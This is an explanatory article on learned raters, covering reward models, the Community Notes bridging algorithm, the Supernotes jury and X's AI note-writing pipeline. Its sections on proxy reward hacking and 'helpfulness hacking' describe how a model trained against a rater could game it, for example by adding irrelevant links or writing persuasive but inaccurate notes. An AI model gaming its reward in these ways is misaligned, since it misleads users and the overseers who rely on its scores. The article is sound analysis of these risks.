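# How reliable learned raters are when language models help produce their training targets

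## What a learned rater is and how model output gets into its targets

A learned rater is a model that predicts how people would judge a text, or assigns the judgement in their place. Developers of language models use learned raters to grade answers during training and to pick the best of several drafts. The team behind Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), uses them to predict which notes people will find helpful. Learned raters are all built in much the same way. Somebody collects human judgements, fits a model to them, and uses the model to rate texts that no person has rated. The label the model is trained to reproduce is its target. Language models now write many of the texts that people judge and supply some of the labels, so it is no longer clear whose judgement a learned rater predicts.

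Film recommendation is a familiar example. A subscriber has rated thirty films out of many thousands, and the streaming service has to decide which of the others to suggest. The subscriber can't rate films they haven't seen, so the service predicts those ratings from the subscriber's past ratings and other people's. The Netflix Prize competition made this technique famous, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts.

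Judgements of text are scarce for the same reason, and they are also harder to automate than checking a sum. No formula scores a summary or a letter of apology, because either can be good or bad in many ways at once. A learned rater instead infers one overall notion of "goodness" from the choices people make. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes the reward model, the best-known kind of learned rater, in this way.

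### Reward models

A reward model is a learned rater whose score developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. The raw material is usually a set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To get from such choices to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score and turns the lead of one response over another into a chance of winning. If responses A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, a person prefers A, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out, with probability

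$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \quad \text{or } \sigma(r_A - r_B) \text{ for short}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly build a reward model by attaching a small layer to a language model so that it returns a single number. They then train the whole model to score the responses people chose above the ones people rejected. Each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the score of the chosen response and $r^-$ is the score of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training pushes the scores toward the order people chose.

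The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

A higher score means that the people who produced the comparisons would be more likely to prefer the response, but those people may disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of them like short answers and 40% like long ones. The best-fitting model scores the short answer about 0.4 points higher, a mild preference that may describe none of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the sampling of people and the choice of loss already determine how their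 preferences are combined.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade texts, is a learned rater in a looser sense. It may be built without any comparisons from the people whose view it stands in for. In that case, human labels are used later, to calibrate it.

### Community Notes and the bridging algorithm

Community Notes supplies a different kind of target on a very large scale. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have also been able to submit AI-written notes, which a language model drafts, but only people rate them. An algorithm then gives each note one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful, or Needs More Ratings if the ratings are inconclusive. Only Helpful notes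 appear to all users under the post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that only 10.0% of the 437,396 notes it counted up to July 2024 had ever reached that status.

At first, the programme labelled a note Helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. Contributors tend to approve notes from their own political side and reject those from the other, so a large enough faction could get a note labelled Helpful on its own. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, the platform replaced this rule on 28 February 2022 with the bridging algorithm, which favours notes found helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

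Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, gave the first full account of it, under the programme's original name. The method is the one behind film recommendations, turned to another use. The algorithm predicts the rating that contributor $u$ gives note $n$ as a sum:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The terms are these:

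- $\mu$ is the overall tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$, the contributor's intercept, is that person's leniency compared with everybody else.
- $i_n$, the note's intercept, is how helpful people find the note once leniency and viewpoint have had their share. This is the helpfulness score.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the factors, the positions of the contributor and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two lie on the same side of zero and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

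The algorithm infers a scale of viewpoints from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, by placing people who judge notes alike close together. On X, this scale follows left-right politics fairly closely. A favourable rating can come from a lenient contributor, a shared viewpoint or a helpful note, and only the last raises the helpfulness score. In the 2022 version, a note was labelled Helpful at a score of 0.40 or more and Not Helpful at −0.08 or less.

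A small example shows the arithmetic. Let $\mu$ be 0.2, and let two contributors have intercepts of 0 and factors of +1 and −1, so that they sit on opposite sides. If both rate a note 1, the formula has to satisfy

$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 + i_n - f_n = 1,$$

which gives $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.8$. The note is well above the threshold. If the first contributor rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the right-hand sides become 1 and 0, and the solution is $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 0.5$. The formula books much of the first contributor's approval as shared viewpoint, and the note stays below 0.4.

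Extra votes from one side don't raise a note's helpfulness score. If nine contributors with a factor of +1 rate the second note 1 and a single contributor with a factor of −1 rates it 0, the same values still fit all ten ratings exactly. The note's score stays at 0.3, even though its 90% approval is enough to pass the old rule.

When only the +1 side has voted, nine ratings of 1 fix only the sum $i_n + f_n = 0.8$, and any split between the two would fit. The algorithm chooses a split by regularisation, which adds a penalty on large values to its prediction errors. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts at 0.15 and the one on factors at 0.03, so a value of the same size is penalised five times as heavily in the intercept, which is the helpfulness score, as in the factor, which represents viewpoint. With the contributors' own values held fixed, the split with the smallest penalty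 puts about 0.67 in the factor and 0.13 in the helpfulness score. A note therefore has to win approval from both sides before its score can rise far.

As a side effect, the penalty gives notes with few ratings scores closer to zero, because it stays fixed while the evidence counteracting it grows with each rating. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this disadvantages notes that arrive late and collect fewer ratings, whatever their quality.

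The current system also includes several other scoring models and a rule that a note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*). The divided note in the example would also narrowly fail this rule. Since 2022 the algorithm has filtered contributors as well. It fits the formula once, drops contributors whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and fits it again. In the original data, this filter and a similar check on note authors removed about half of the contributors and half of the ratings.

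The bridging algorithm can't score a note until it has ratings, and its core formula doesn't use the note's text. Developers build helpfulness predictors, learned raters that use the text to predict a note's outcome before ratings are available. One example is the simulated jury in Supernotes, a system that merges several proposed notes into one. Such a predictor's target is either a person's rating or the status that the bridging algorithm computes from many ratings.

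A status is an unusual training target because it is itself the output of a statistical model whose settings someone chose. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the formula with two viewpoint scales instead of one and found a second line of disagreement, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divide people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second scale and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse, but a predictor trained on published statuses will learn to give such notes lower scores without any information about why they went unpublished. Chuai and colleagues also found that 30.2% of the notes that reached Helpful status later lost it, so the same note can be a positive example in one month's training data and a negative one in the next.

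### How model output enters the targets

The description so far would also fit a system in which people write all the texts and supply all the labels. Language models can be used at four points, and they cause different problems at each.

In the most familiar case, people rate texts that a model wrote. The standard comparison in training chat assistants works this way, with a person choosing between two responses from a language model. The label is the person's sincere judgment, but people have blind spots, and a model rewarded for pleasing them may find those blind spots more reliably than a human writer would. A person may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and a reward model that fits such labels will score confidence as quality. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) foresee the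 same problem with AI-written notes, which could become persuasive and neutral in tone without being accurate. They add that the bridging algorithm's designers calibrated it on human-written notes. A cut-off that separated good human notes from bad ones may not do so for AI-written notes, because their polish is no longer a sign of how much work went into them.

A model can also supply the label itself. Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, replaced part of the human preference labels with feedback from a model that followed written principles. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 vote on which of two stories was better, and kept only the pairs on which they largely agreed as training data. A rater trained on such labels is likely to inherit the labelling models' taste. If they overvalue ornate prose, the rater will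 too, and it will still show excellent accuracy when tested on more labels from the same models. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it keeps pairs affected by a shared preference because the models agree on them.

A model's labels can replace a person's better on some questions than on others, even within one task. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), by De, Slaughter and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sorted contributors' suggestions for improving notes, and two people sorted a random 100 of them for comparison. Cohen's kappa measured their agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 the level expected by chance. The model's kappa with the two people was 0.89 and 0.91 for how much evidence a suggestion contained, but only 0.64 and 0.61 for how actionable it was. The two people's kappa with each other on actionability was 0.95, so they evidently shared an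 understanding of "actionable" that the model lacked. The human sample was needed to learn which of the model's two sets of labels could be trusted.

Model output can also enter the targets when a person gives the label after a model has helped or influenced them. This influence can be deliberate, as in Li and colleagues' suggestion that two AI systems could debate a note's merits, one attacking its sources and the other defending them, before a contributor rates it. It can also be accidental. When a post has both an AI-written note and a human one, a contributor may judge the human note in light of what they learned from the AI one. This possibility complicated Li and Bakker's comparison of the two kinds of notes on X, because nobody knows in which order contributors read them.

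This kind of help may well improve individual labels if the model is right, but it can make the labels less independent. Agreement among ten people is good evidence if they reached their verdicts separately. But if they all read the same model-written summary, a mistake in it can turn up in all ten labels, without the disagreement that usually signals an error. This would be a problem for the bridging algorithm, which treats agreement between opposed contributors as a sign of helpfulness, because a shared source of error can produce that agreement.

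Finally, a model can change which items have labels without changing any of the labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) had a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, evaluate each response pair in a training set drawn partly from professional human annotators, and dropped every pair where the model's final preference contradicted the existing label. This is a reasonable step, since some of those labels must be mistakes. But in other cases the people will have seen something the model missed, and a learned rater could have learned most from those pairs. On X, models also affect what contributors get to rate, because they choose posts for AI-written notes, reject drafts and delete notes that are doing badly.

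Statisticians call labels selective when they exist only for the items that an earlier decision let through. The resulting error is easy to miss because it makes the learned rater look more accurate than it is. Suppose a filtering model keeps the 800 of 1,000 comparisons where it agrees with the human label. A learned rater that gets 90% of these right and half of the other 200 is right 82% of the time overall, but a test on only the 800 that were kept will show 90% accuracy.

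These cases overlap in practice. The labels in *Rewarding Creativity* come from models, and agreement among the same models decides which pairs survive.

### Calibration, discrimination and proxy reward hacking

A learned rater can be good in one respect and useless in another, so the word "accuracy" is too coarse to describe what can go wrong.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives each note in a group a 0.7 probability of turning out Helpful, about 70% of them should. Discrimination is the ability to rank better texts above worse ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen Helpful note scores higher than a randomly chosen note that isn't Helpful, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has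 an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

If 10 of 100 notes become Helpful, roughly the share on X, a predictor that gives every note a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the notes it marks 0.1 are Helpful. But it can't help anyone choose between notes, and its AUC is 0.5. Another predictor gives the 10 Helpful notes 0.9 and the other 90 notes 0.6. It ranks every Helpful note above all the others, so its AUC is 1, but its probabilities imply that about 63 notes will be Helpful.

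Which property matters depends on the job. Discrimination is enough to pick the best of five drafts, but the probabilities themselves have to be right to decide whether that draft deserves people's time, or to estimate what share of a model's answers people would accept. A reward model's probabilities can change without affecting its discrimination. If all its scores are doubled, it still picks the same winner in every pair, so its pairwise accuracy does not change, but a lead that meant a 73% chance of winning now means 88%.

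Both measures also depend on which items are in the test and who labelled them. Andreou and Sirivianos checked an earlier, one-scale refit of the bridging formula against X's own decisions and got an AUC of 0.993 for separating Helpful notes from Not Helpful ones. For separating Helpful notes from all others, including the undecided ones, the AUC was 0.880. The fit was the same in both tests, and the AUC dropped because the second test included the hard cases. A learned rater that follows an AI labeller can be perfectly calibrated to that labeller but not to people. Of the texts it scores at 0.7, the labeller approves 70%, but people might approve 55%.

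A learned rater that passes such tests can still fail once somebody optimises against it. Proxy reward hacking means raising a learned rater's score while the human judgement it stands for stays the same or falls. This can happen without ill intent, because every learned rater overrates some texts and a search for high scores will tend to find them. Links are a plausible example. According to a study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, the odds that people judge a note helpful are 2.33 times higher if it links to an external source. A helpfulness predictor may well learn to favour links, which would work well on notes by careful people. A language model trained against the predictor could then learn to add links that have little to do with the claim. This would raise the score without better informing contributors who click on the links.

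Li and colleagues propose training note-writing models in roughly this way, with precautions. A reward model would predict how different types of contributor would rate a note, and a further step would compute the expected helpfulness score from those ratings and use it as the reward. They warn that a naive version would quickly converge on safe, bland notes, and suggest also rewarding novel style or framing.

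The danger they call "helpfulness hacking" is different from a predictor's scores drifting away from what people think. In helpfulness hacking, contributors really do rate the note more highly, but their rating doesn't match how true it is. Fresh human ratings will show when a predictor has drifted, but somebody has to check the facts to catch a false note that people like.

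## Predicting how people will rate a note: the Supernotes jury

In 2024, Soham De, Michiel Bakker, Jay Baxter and Martin Saveski found that for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note had won enough support from people with different views to be shown publicly. They suspected that several failed notes might together contain the material for a good one, so they built Supernotes, in which a language model drafts many merged versions and a learned rater picks the one that contributors are most likely to accept. The design needs a learned rater because no group of volunteers would read a hundred versions of the same correction.

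### From a hundred drafts to one note

The system begins with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that period. It receives the post and the existing notes, and writes 100 candidates.

A neural network then predicts how individual contributors would rate each candidate. It takes an embedding of the post and an embedding of the note, each a list of 512 numbers that represents the text's content. It also takes two numbers that the bridging algorithm has estimated from past ratings, one for the contributor's leniency and one for their position on the scale of viewpoints. The network outputs a probability for each rating the contributor could give.

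The system assembles a jury of contributors, simulates their ratings of each candidate note and passes these to the bridging algorithm, which computes a helpfulness score as if the ratings were real. A filter removes candidates that break basic principles of good fact-checking. The highest-scoring remaining candidate is the Supernote.

Simulating votes is a less direct way to predict a note's status, but it lets a model learn from every vote instead of from one status label per note. If X changes the rule for assigning statuses, those labels go out of date, whereas users of a model trained on votes can change the rule for combining them without retraining it.

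The network represents each juror with only two numbers, leniency and viewpoint. It therefore treats a virologist and an electrician with the same numbers as the same juror, even when the post is about vaccines. It also works only from the text and can't open links, so it may well give an invented statistic the same score as a real one.

### Why the jury's ratings are random draws

The network produces probabilities, but the bridging algorithm requires ratings as input. Converting the probabilities by giving each juror their most likely rating makes the jury far too unanimous.

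If every contributor, whatever their viewpoint, has a 55% chance of rating a candidate note helpful and a 45% chance of rating it not helpful, the most likely rating is "helpful" for every juror. With an overall tendency $\mu$ of 0.2 and juror intercepts of 0, as in the earlier example, unanimous approval gives a helpfulness score of 0.8, twice the threshold for Helpful status. For a slightly worse note, with a 45% chance of being rated helpful and a 55% chance of being rated not helpful, the most likely rating is "not helpful" for every juror, and the score falls to −0.2, low enough for Not Helpful status.

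Supernotes instead draws each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. Out of 100 jurors, about 55 approve the first version and about 45 the second, so the scores are roughly 0.35 and 0.25. Both notes stay below 0.40, which is sensible for notes that about half of people like. The draws add some randomness, which a larger jury reduces.

Drawing each juror's rating at random from the predicted probabilities depends much more on calibration than using the likeliest rating does. Suppose the network gives every juror a 90% chance of approving a note when the true chance is 60%. The likeliest rating is "helpful" at either figure, so the error makes no difference there, but with random draws it raises the note's score from about 0.4 to about 0.7.

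Even perfectly calibrated ratings don't guarantee a calibrated verdict on the note. For example, the network might give every juror a 70% chance of approving each note in a group. Half the notes have sound sources and win 90% approval, while the other half have sources that don't support the claim and win only 50%. The network can't tell the two halves apart, but its 70% is correct on average. The simulated jury gives every note a score of about 0.5 and predicts that all of them will pass. The real scores are 0.7 for the well-sourced notes and 0.3 for the others, so half of them fail. The error arises because simulated jurors make their mistakes independently, whereas real contributors can all click on the same bad link. Detecting it would require comparing predicted and actual scores note by note.

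### Tests on past ratings

The team split 2.1 million ratings by date, so that the test set contained only ratings from after the training period. This is closer to real use than a random split, which could put some of a note's ratings in the training data and others in the test set. The AUC for separating favourable from unfavourable ratings was 0.85.

Some of this success comes from predicting the contributor's habits rather than the note's quality. Contributors vary in how lenient they are, and partisans tend to approve of notes that suit their side. A network could use these habits to predict ratings and still be poor at telling good notes from bad ones.

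Choosing between notes on the same post is a better test, because neither the topic nor a generally lenient jury favours one note over another. The system picked the best existing note 70% of the time overall, 76% when there were two notes and 49% on the posts with the most notes. The accuracy of guessing would also fall, from half with two notes to at most a third with more, so the jury kept a clear advantage over chance.

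### Tests with people

Nobody had rated the Supernotes, so past ratings couldn't show whether people would like them. The team recruited 42 participants, who gave 1,008 ratings on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time.

The test included only posts whose Supernote the simulated jury had already scored above 0.4 and above the best existing note, so the 100 posts weren't a random sample of posts with notes. The 75.2% therefore measures how often people agree with the jury when it favours the Supernote, which is useful to a platform that plans to publish Supernotes under the same conditions. It doesn't measure how many posts would get a worthwhile Supernote, or whether the jury was right about the posts it excluded. People might have preferred the Supernote just as often on those posts, so the result doesn't show whether the entry condition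 helped.

The 1,008 ratings are also not all independent. Each participant supplied 24 on average, so a few people with a strong preference for polished summaries could have shifted the result.

The comparison with existing notes can't separate the effect of the jury's selection from that of GPT-4o-mini, which may write better than most volunteers. A follow-up experiment compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates that the same model had written from the same material, so any advantage had to come from the selection. The Supernote won 61.5% of the time.

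The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough way to combine the two results. A win rate of 75.2% corresponds to a lead of 1.11 points, and 61.5% to a lead of 0.47. If the posts and participants were similar enough to share one scale, a random candidate would lead the best existing note by 0.64 points and beat it about 65% of the time. On this estimate, rewriting contributed somewhat more than selection, which still added 0.47 points.

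None of these experiments established that a Supernote would have become Helpful on X. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) list Supernotes among the systems tested offline with recruited participants, whereas contributors on X choose which notes to rate.

### From human-written notes to model-written ones

The network learned from ratings of existing notes, which contributors had submitted before X admitted AI writers, and then scored candidates written by a language model. The AUC of 0.85 and the 70% success rate were both measured on existing notes. Only the 61.5% win rate measures how well the network chose among model-written notes. A jury that had learned nothing relevant would have won about half of those comparisons, so some of what the network learned must have carried over to model-written notes.

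It is harder to say how much carried over. Candidates that one model writes from the same few notes are likely to resemble each other, and people's tastes differ, so even an excellent jury's picks might not have won much more often. Supernotes is also a fairly easy case, because the candidates reuse facts that contributors had already found and differ mostly in wording from the existing notes. When a model does its own research, the facts and sources may also differ from anything in the training data.

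The link between citations and higher ratings in human-written notes clearly fails to carry over to notes written by language models. Li and Bakker related contributors' ratings on X to features of the notes, including length, readability, toxicity and number of citations. Among human-written notes, ratings were 0.050 points higher for each standard deviation increase in citations. Among model-written notes, the estimated difference was −0.002, or practically zero. A predictor that had learned the pattern from human-written notes would overrate a model-written note by about 0.1 points if its citation count was two standard deviations above average.

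The regression can't explain the difference, but citations, like polish, may be a sign of effort in a volunteer's note and routine in a model's.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that length distorts the ratings, even though model-written notes are often longer. Length didn't significantly predict ratings in Li and Bakker's analysis. *GitSearch* (2026), by Sahajpreet Singh, Kokil Jaidka and Min-Yen Kan, describes a system that searches for missing information and then writes notes. Its notes averaged 225 characters, against 188 for human-written ones. People still rated them as more helpful after the analysis controlled for length, and length had no significant effect.

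### Predicting the status and the reasons for it

A more direct approach is to skip the simulated votes and predict the outcome. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *COMMUNITYNOTES*, assembled a dataset for this from 104,966 posts and their notes, covering January 2021 to December 2024. A model receives a post and a note and predicts whether the note was rated helpful and for what reasons. Contributors can tick reasons when they rate, and the dataset has eight for helpful notes, such as good sources, and ten for unhelpful ones, such as argumentative language. X's algorithm assigns the two best-supported reasons to each note. If it can't find two, the note goes back to Needs More Ratings.

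Xing and colleagues report high F1 scores for helpfulness. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. On English notes, Mistral-7B, a language model they fine-tuned on the data, scored 0.920. Smaller models that read text but don't generate it, such as BERT and DeBERTa, scored between 0.866 and 0.896.

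Xing and colleagues made the task easier by removing every undecided note (status Needs More Ratings) before concluding that it is relatively easy. According to Miller and colleagues, 10.4% of human-written notes become Helpful, 9.0% become Not Helpful, and about four out of five remain undecided, even without counting undecided notes that have fewer than ten ratings. Undecided notes were also the hard cases in Andreou and Sirivianos's test. Xing and colleagues also didn't split the training and test data by date, so notes about the same rumour could appear in both.

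The dataset is also unbalanced, since all the remaining notes were Helpful on roughly two thirds of the posts. If the F1 score refers to Helpful notes, a program that labelled every note Helpful would score about 0.80. Before fine-tuning, the language models Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than that, at 0.761 and 0.636. Fine-tuning on past outcomes improved performance, which suggests that general knowledge of what makes a good correction is not enough to predict which notes these contributors will rate Helpful.

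Predicting the reasons was much harder, and no model reached 0.70. The largest DeBERTa model had an F1 of 0.794 for notes that addressed the claim and 0.658 for argumentative or biased ones, but only 0.345 for notes that contributors had marked as incorrect. Part of the gap is explained by sample size, since the test had 780 incorrect notes and 1,454 argumentative ones. But spotting a factual error also usually takes outside knowledge, whereas a model can detect argumentative wording from the note alone. A filter built on such a predictor would probably be better at removing argumentative notes than incorrect ones.

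Part of the problem may be that X doesn't define its reasons clearly. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o write a definition of each reason from 40 examples, and improved the definitions with an automatic search. Adding these definitions to the prompt raised the F1 of Llama without fine-tuning from 0.126 to 0.344 for reasons and from 0.636 to 0.785 for helpfulness. Fine-tuned models gained less than 0.02, evidently because they had already learned most of the information in the definitions from the labels.

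High scores on the dataset were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Xing and colleagues tested their helpfulness predictors, without further training, on detecting when the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two of the smaller models, RoBERTa-base and ModernBERT-large, had scored 0.876 and 0.888 on helpfulness, but scored 0.612 and 0.808 on the new task. Some loss was inevitable because judging evidence is a different task from judging helpfulness. But the helpfulness scores didn't show that RoBERTa-base would lose so much more than ModernBERT-large, and scores on human-written notes could be just as poor a guide to performance on model-written ones.

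### Newer models and finer ratings

X has since put this kind of predictor into use. Miller and colleagues describe how its own AI note-writer uses a model trained on contributors' ratings and note statuses to choose among its drafts.

Newer language models still don't match human ratings closely. *GitSearch* used GPT-5.2 to judge how helpful 300 notes were. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.449 with people's, where 1 would mean that both ranked the notes in the same order.

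Agreement was even weaker on Weibo, a Chinese social network that reviews users' corrections, known as annotations, before displaying them. In *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), six experienced users of the feature rated 2,000 annotations from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. None of the ten models tested had an average correlation with these ratings above 0.245, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without any training for the task. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.211, and its ratings were much too harsh, with evidence underrated by 1.70 points and objectivity by 1.64.

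Fine-tuning on 20,000 annotations improved the level of the scores more than their order. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model was off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.81 for Gemini and 1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, but its correlation was the same as Gemini's. A model can reduce its average error by learning the typical rating, without getting better at identifying which annotations deserve a higher one.

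The training targets may have limited the fine-tuned models' performance. People rated the test annotations, but Qwen3-4B, a small language model, labelled those used for training. In an earlier check, its labels agreed with human ones at a weighted kappa of 0.662, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. This figure can't be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.24 that the models trained on its labels achieved, because the two come from different measures and different samples. The test also favoured annotations that Weibo had chosen to display. If these were more alike in quality than the rest, every model's correlation would be lower, regardless of who labelled its training data. Retraining one of the models on human labels would show how much of the shortfall came from Qwen, but Fan and colleagues used their human ratings for the test.

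## X's Community Writer: models that draft, filter and delete the notes people rate

In mid-2025, shortly before X admitted AI writers to Community Notes, Li and colleagues published a plan for training such writers on contributors' ratings. They called it reinforcement learning from community feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat assistants with a reward model. The usual method often relies on comparisons from a small group of labellers, while the plan would draw on everyone who rates notes.

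The reward would be a helpfulness score computed from simulated ratings, much as in Supernotes. Supernotes uses the score only to choose among finished drafts, whereas under the plan, training would make the writing model more likely to produce high-scoring drafts. An error in the learned rater would then affect everything the model writes afterwards, instead of a single choice between drafts.

Li and colleagues also listed several other risks. A capable model could assemble respectable-looking evidence for nearly any claim, which would make mistakes harder for contributors to spot. People may lose interest in writing notes once models supply most of them. Contributors could also face more notes than they can rate, so that an important one fails for lack of attention. The bridging algorithm was calibrated on human-written notes and may need adjusting, for example to account for whether a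 person or a model wrote each note.

They suggested screening notes before contributors rate them, to reduce the overload. Screening saves volunteers' time, but a model's predictions then determine which notes ever receive a human label. X has since built a system that works this way.

### Feeds and quotas

On 2 September 2025, X opened its AI Note Writer API, which lets outside programs fetch posts, have a draft scored, submit a note, follow its ratings and delete it. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, describe the API and the Community Writer, X's own AI note-writer. Most of their figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when the team paused all changes to the system to measure it.

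The API offers posts in four feeds, based on how strongly users have signalled that they need a note. Users can formally request a note, or signal more weakly by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. In June the smallest feed had 428 posts a day and the largest had 24,389. Posts appear in the largest feed first and move towards the smaller ones as requests build up, so a developer who wants to submit a note early has to work with weak signals.

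A quota limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

$$h = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{Helpful} + \text{Not Helpful} + \text{Needs More Ratings}}$$

Over the usual 14-day window, the hit rate excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. New writers start with 10 notes a day. After that, a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer drops to 2 notes a day if eight of its last ten decided notes were Not Helpful.

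The rule rewards developers for predicting which notes will fail. Suppose a writer has 100 notes that count, of which 14 are Helpful, 2 are Not Helpful and 84 are undecided. Its hit rate is 12%, which allows 110 notes a day. If the developer had held back 25 of the undecided notes, the hit rate would be 16% and the limit would be 260 notes a day. A good learned rater can more than double a writer's quota this way without improving the notes.

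Avoiding difficult topics has the same effect. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the developer of an outside writer built to correct election rumours says the bot began writing about health because it needed more successful notes. Its notes on innocuous questions, such as what causes body odour, became Helpful, while its notes on the safety of COVID vaccines drew a very negative response. If other developers respond to the quota in the same way, contributors will rate plenty of AI-written notes on easy topics and few on contested ones, so learned raters will have the least data on the topics people disagree about most.

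### Choosing posts and writing drafts

The Community Writer has to qualify and earn its quota like any other AI writer. Its first component, the Notable Post Model, is a small neural network that predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note from any writer, human or AI. Its training examples are posts from the API feeds, labelled by whether they got such a note. The inputs include replies, reposts and views, the author's history on Community Notes, the presence of images or video, and an embedding of the text. The team stores these values every time a post appears in a feed, so the model learns from what was known at the time rather than from view counts the post reached later.

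The target is whether a post gets a Helpful note, not whether the post is misleading. A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so a false post that few people see will usually count as a negative example. This suits a system designed to use volunteers' time well, but a low score is not evidence that a post is accurate.

Over the four weeks, the model passed 17.1% of the posts in the largest feed. Human contributors can write about any post, whatever the model predicts, so their notes can be used to check its filtering. Of all the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, 73.4% were in the largest feed before filtering and 55.8% remained afterward. The model therefore removed about a quarter of the posts in that feed that people had successfully corrected.

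The training labels risk becoming circular. When the filter drops a post, the Community Writer doesn't write about it, so the post is less likely to get a Helpful note. If nobody else corrects it, it enters the next round of training as a post that didn't get a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues kept this effect out of their test by excluding the Community Writer's own notes, but that doesn't remove it from the training labels.

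Two language models then research the remaining posts and draft notes. Grok 4.20 works from a long prompt about what makes a good note. CN Grok, a custom version with further training on Community Notes data, has a shorter prompt because the training replaces many of the instructions. That prompt includes the sources users most often suggested when requesting notes. Both models can search the web and X, and can return no draft if the post doesn't need a note or the evidence is too thin.

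CN Grok comes closest to what Li and colleagues had in mind. Miller and colleagues write that its training used information about what people had previously found helpful, but they don't name the method. The method may have involved simulated ratings from varied contributors and a computed helpfulness score, or something much simpler.

### ClaimOpinion as selector and entry test

Each of the two models writes up to three drafts, and a learned rater called ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. X built ClaimOpinion by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict the status of past notes and the reasons contributors ticked when rating them. It estimates whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. According to X's developer documentation, *Evaluate Community Notes*, the rater takes a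 post and a draft's text and returns a single score.

Choosing the best of three drafts will rarely select one that exploits a flaw in the learned rater. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A more serious limitation is that the score doesn't measure whether the post needs a note. A note can address a claim precisely and neutrally even though the post was a joke. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study of the first seven months of AI-written notes, found that 50.6% of the unfavourable ratings on them gave "note not needed" as a reason. ClaimOpinion can't do much about this complaint, because the drafts it compares are all about the same post.

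X also uses ClaimOpinion to decide which outside writers may submit notes to contributors at all. A new writer first produces trial notes, and X checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse.
- At least 30% must have a ClaimOpinion score above the bottom fifth of scores for Helpful notes.
- No more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

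The ClaimOpinion thresholds are lenient. In a typical batch of 50 Helpful notes, about 40 would score above the bottom fifth and two or three would fall in the bottom twentieth. A new writer needs only 15 of 50 notes above the first cutoff and can have up to 15 below the second. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 5 failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted the 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 went on to publish.

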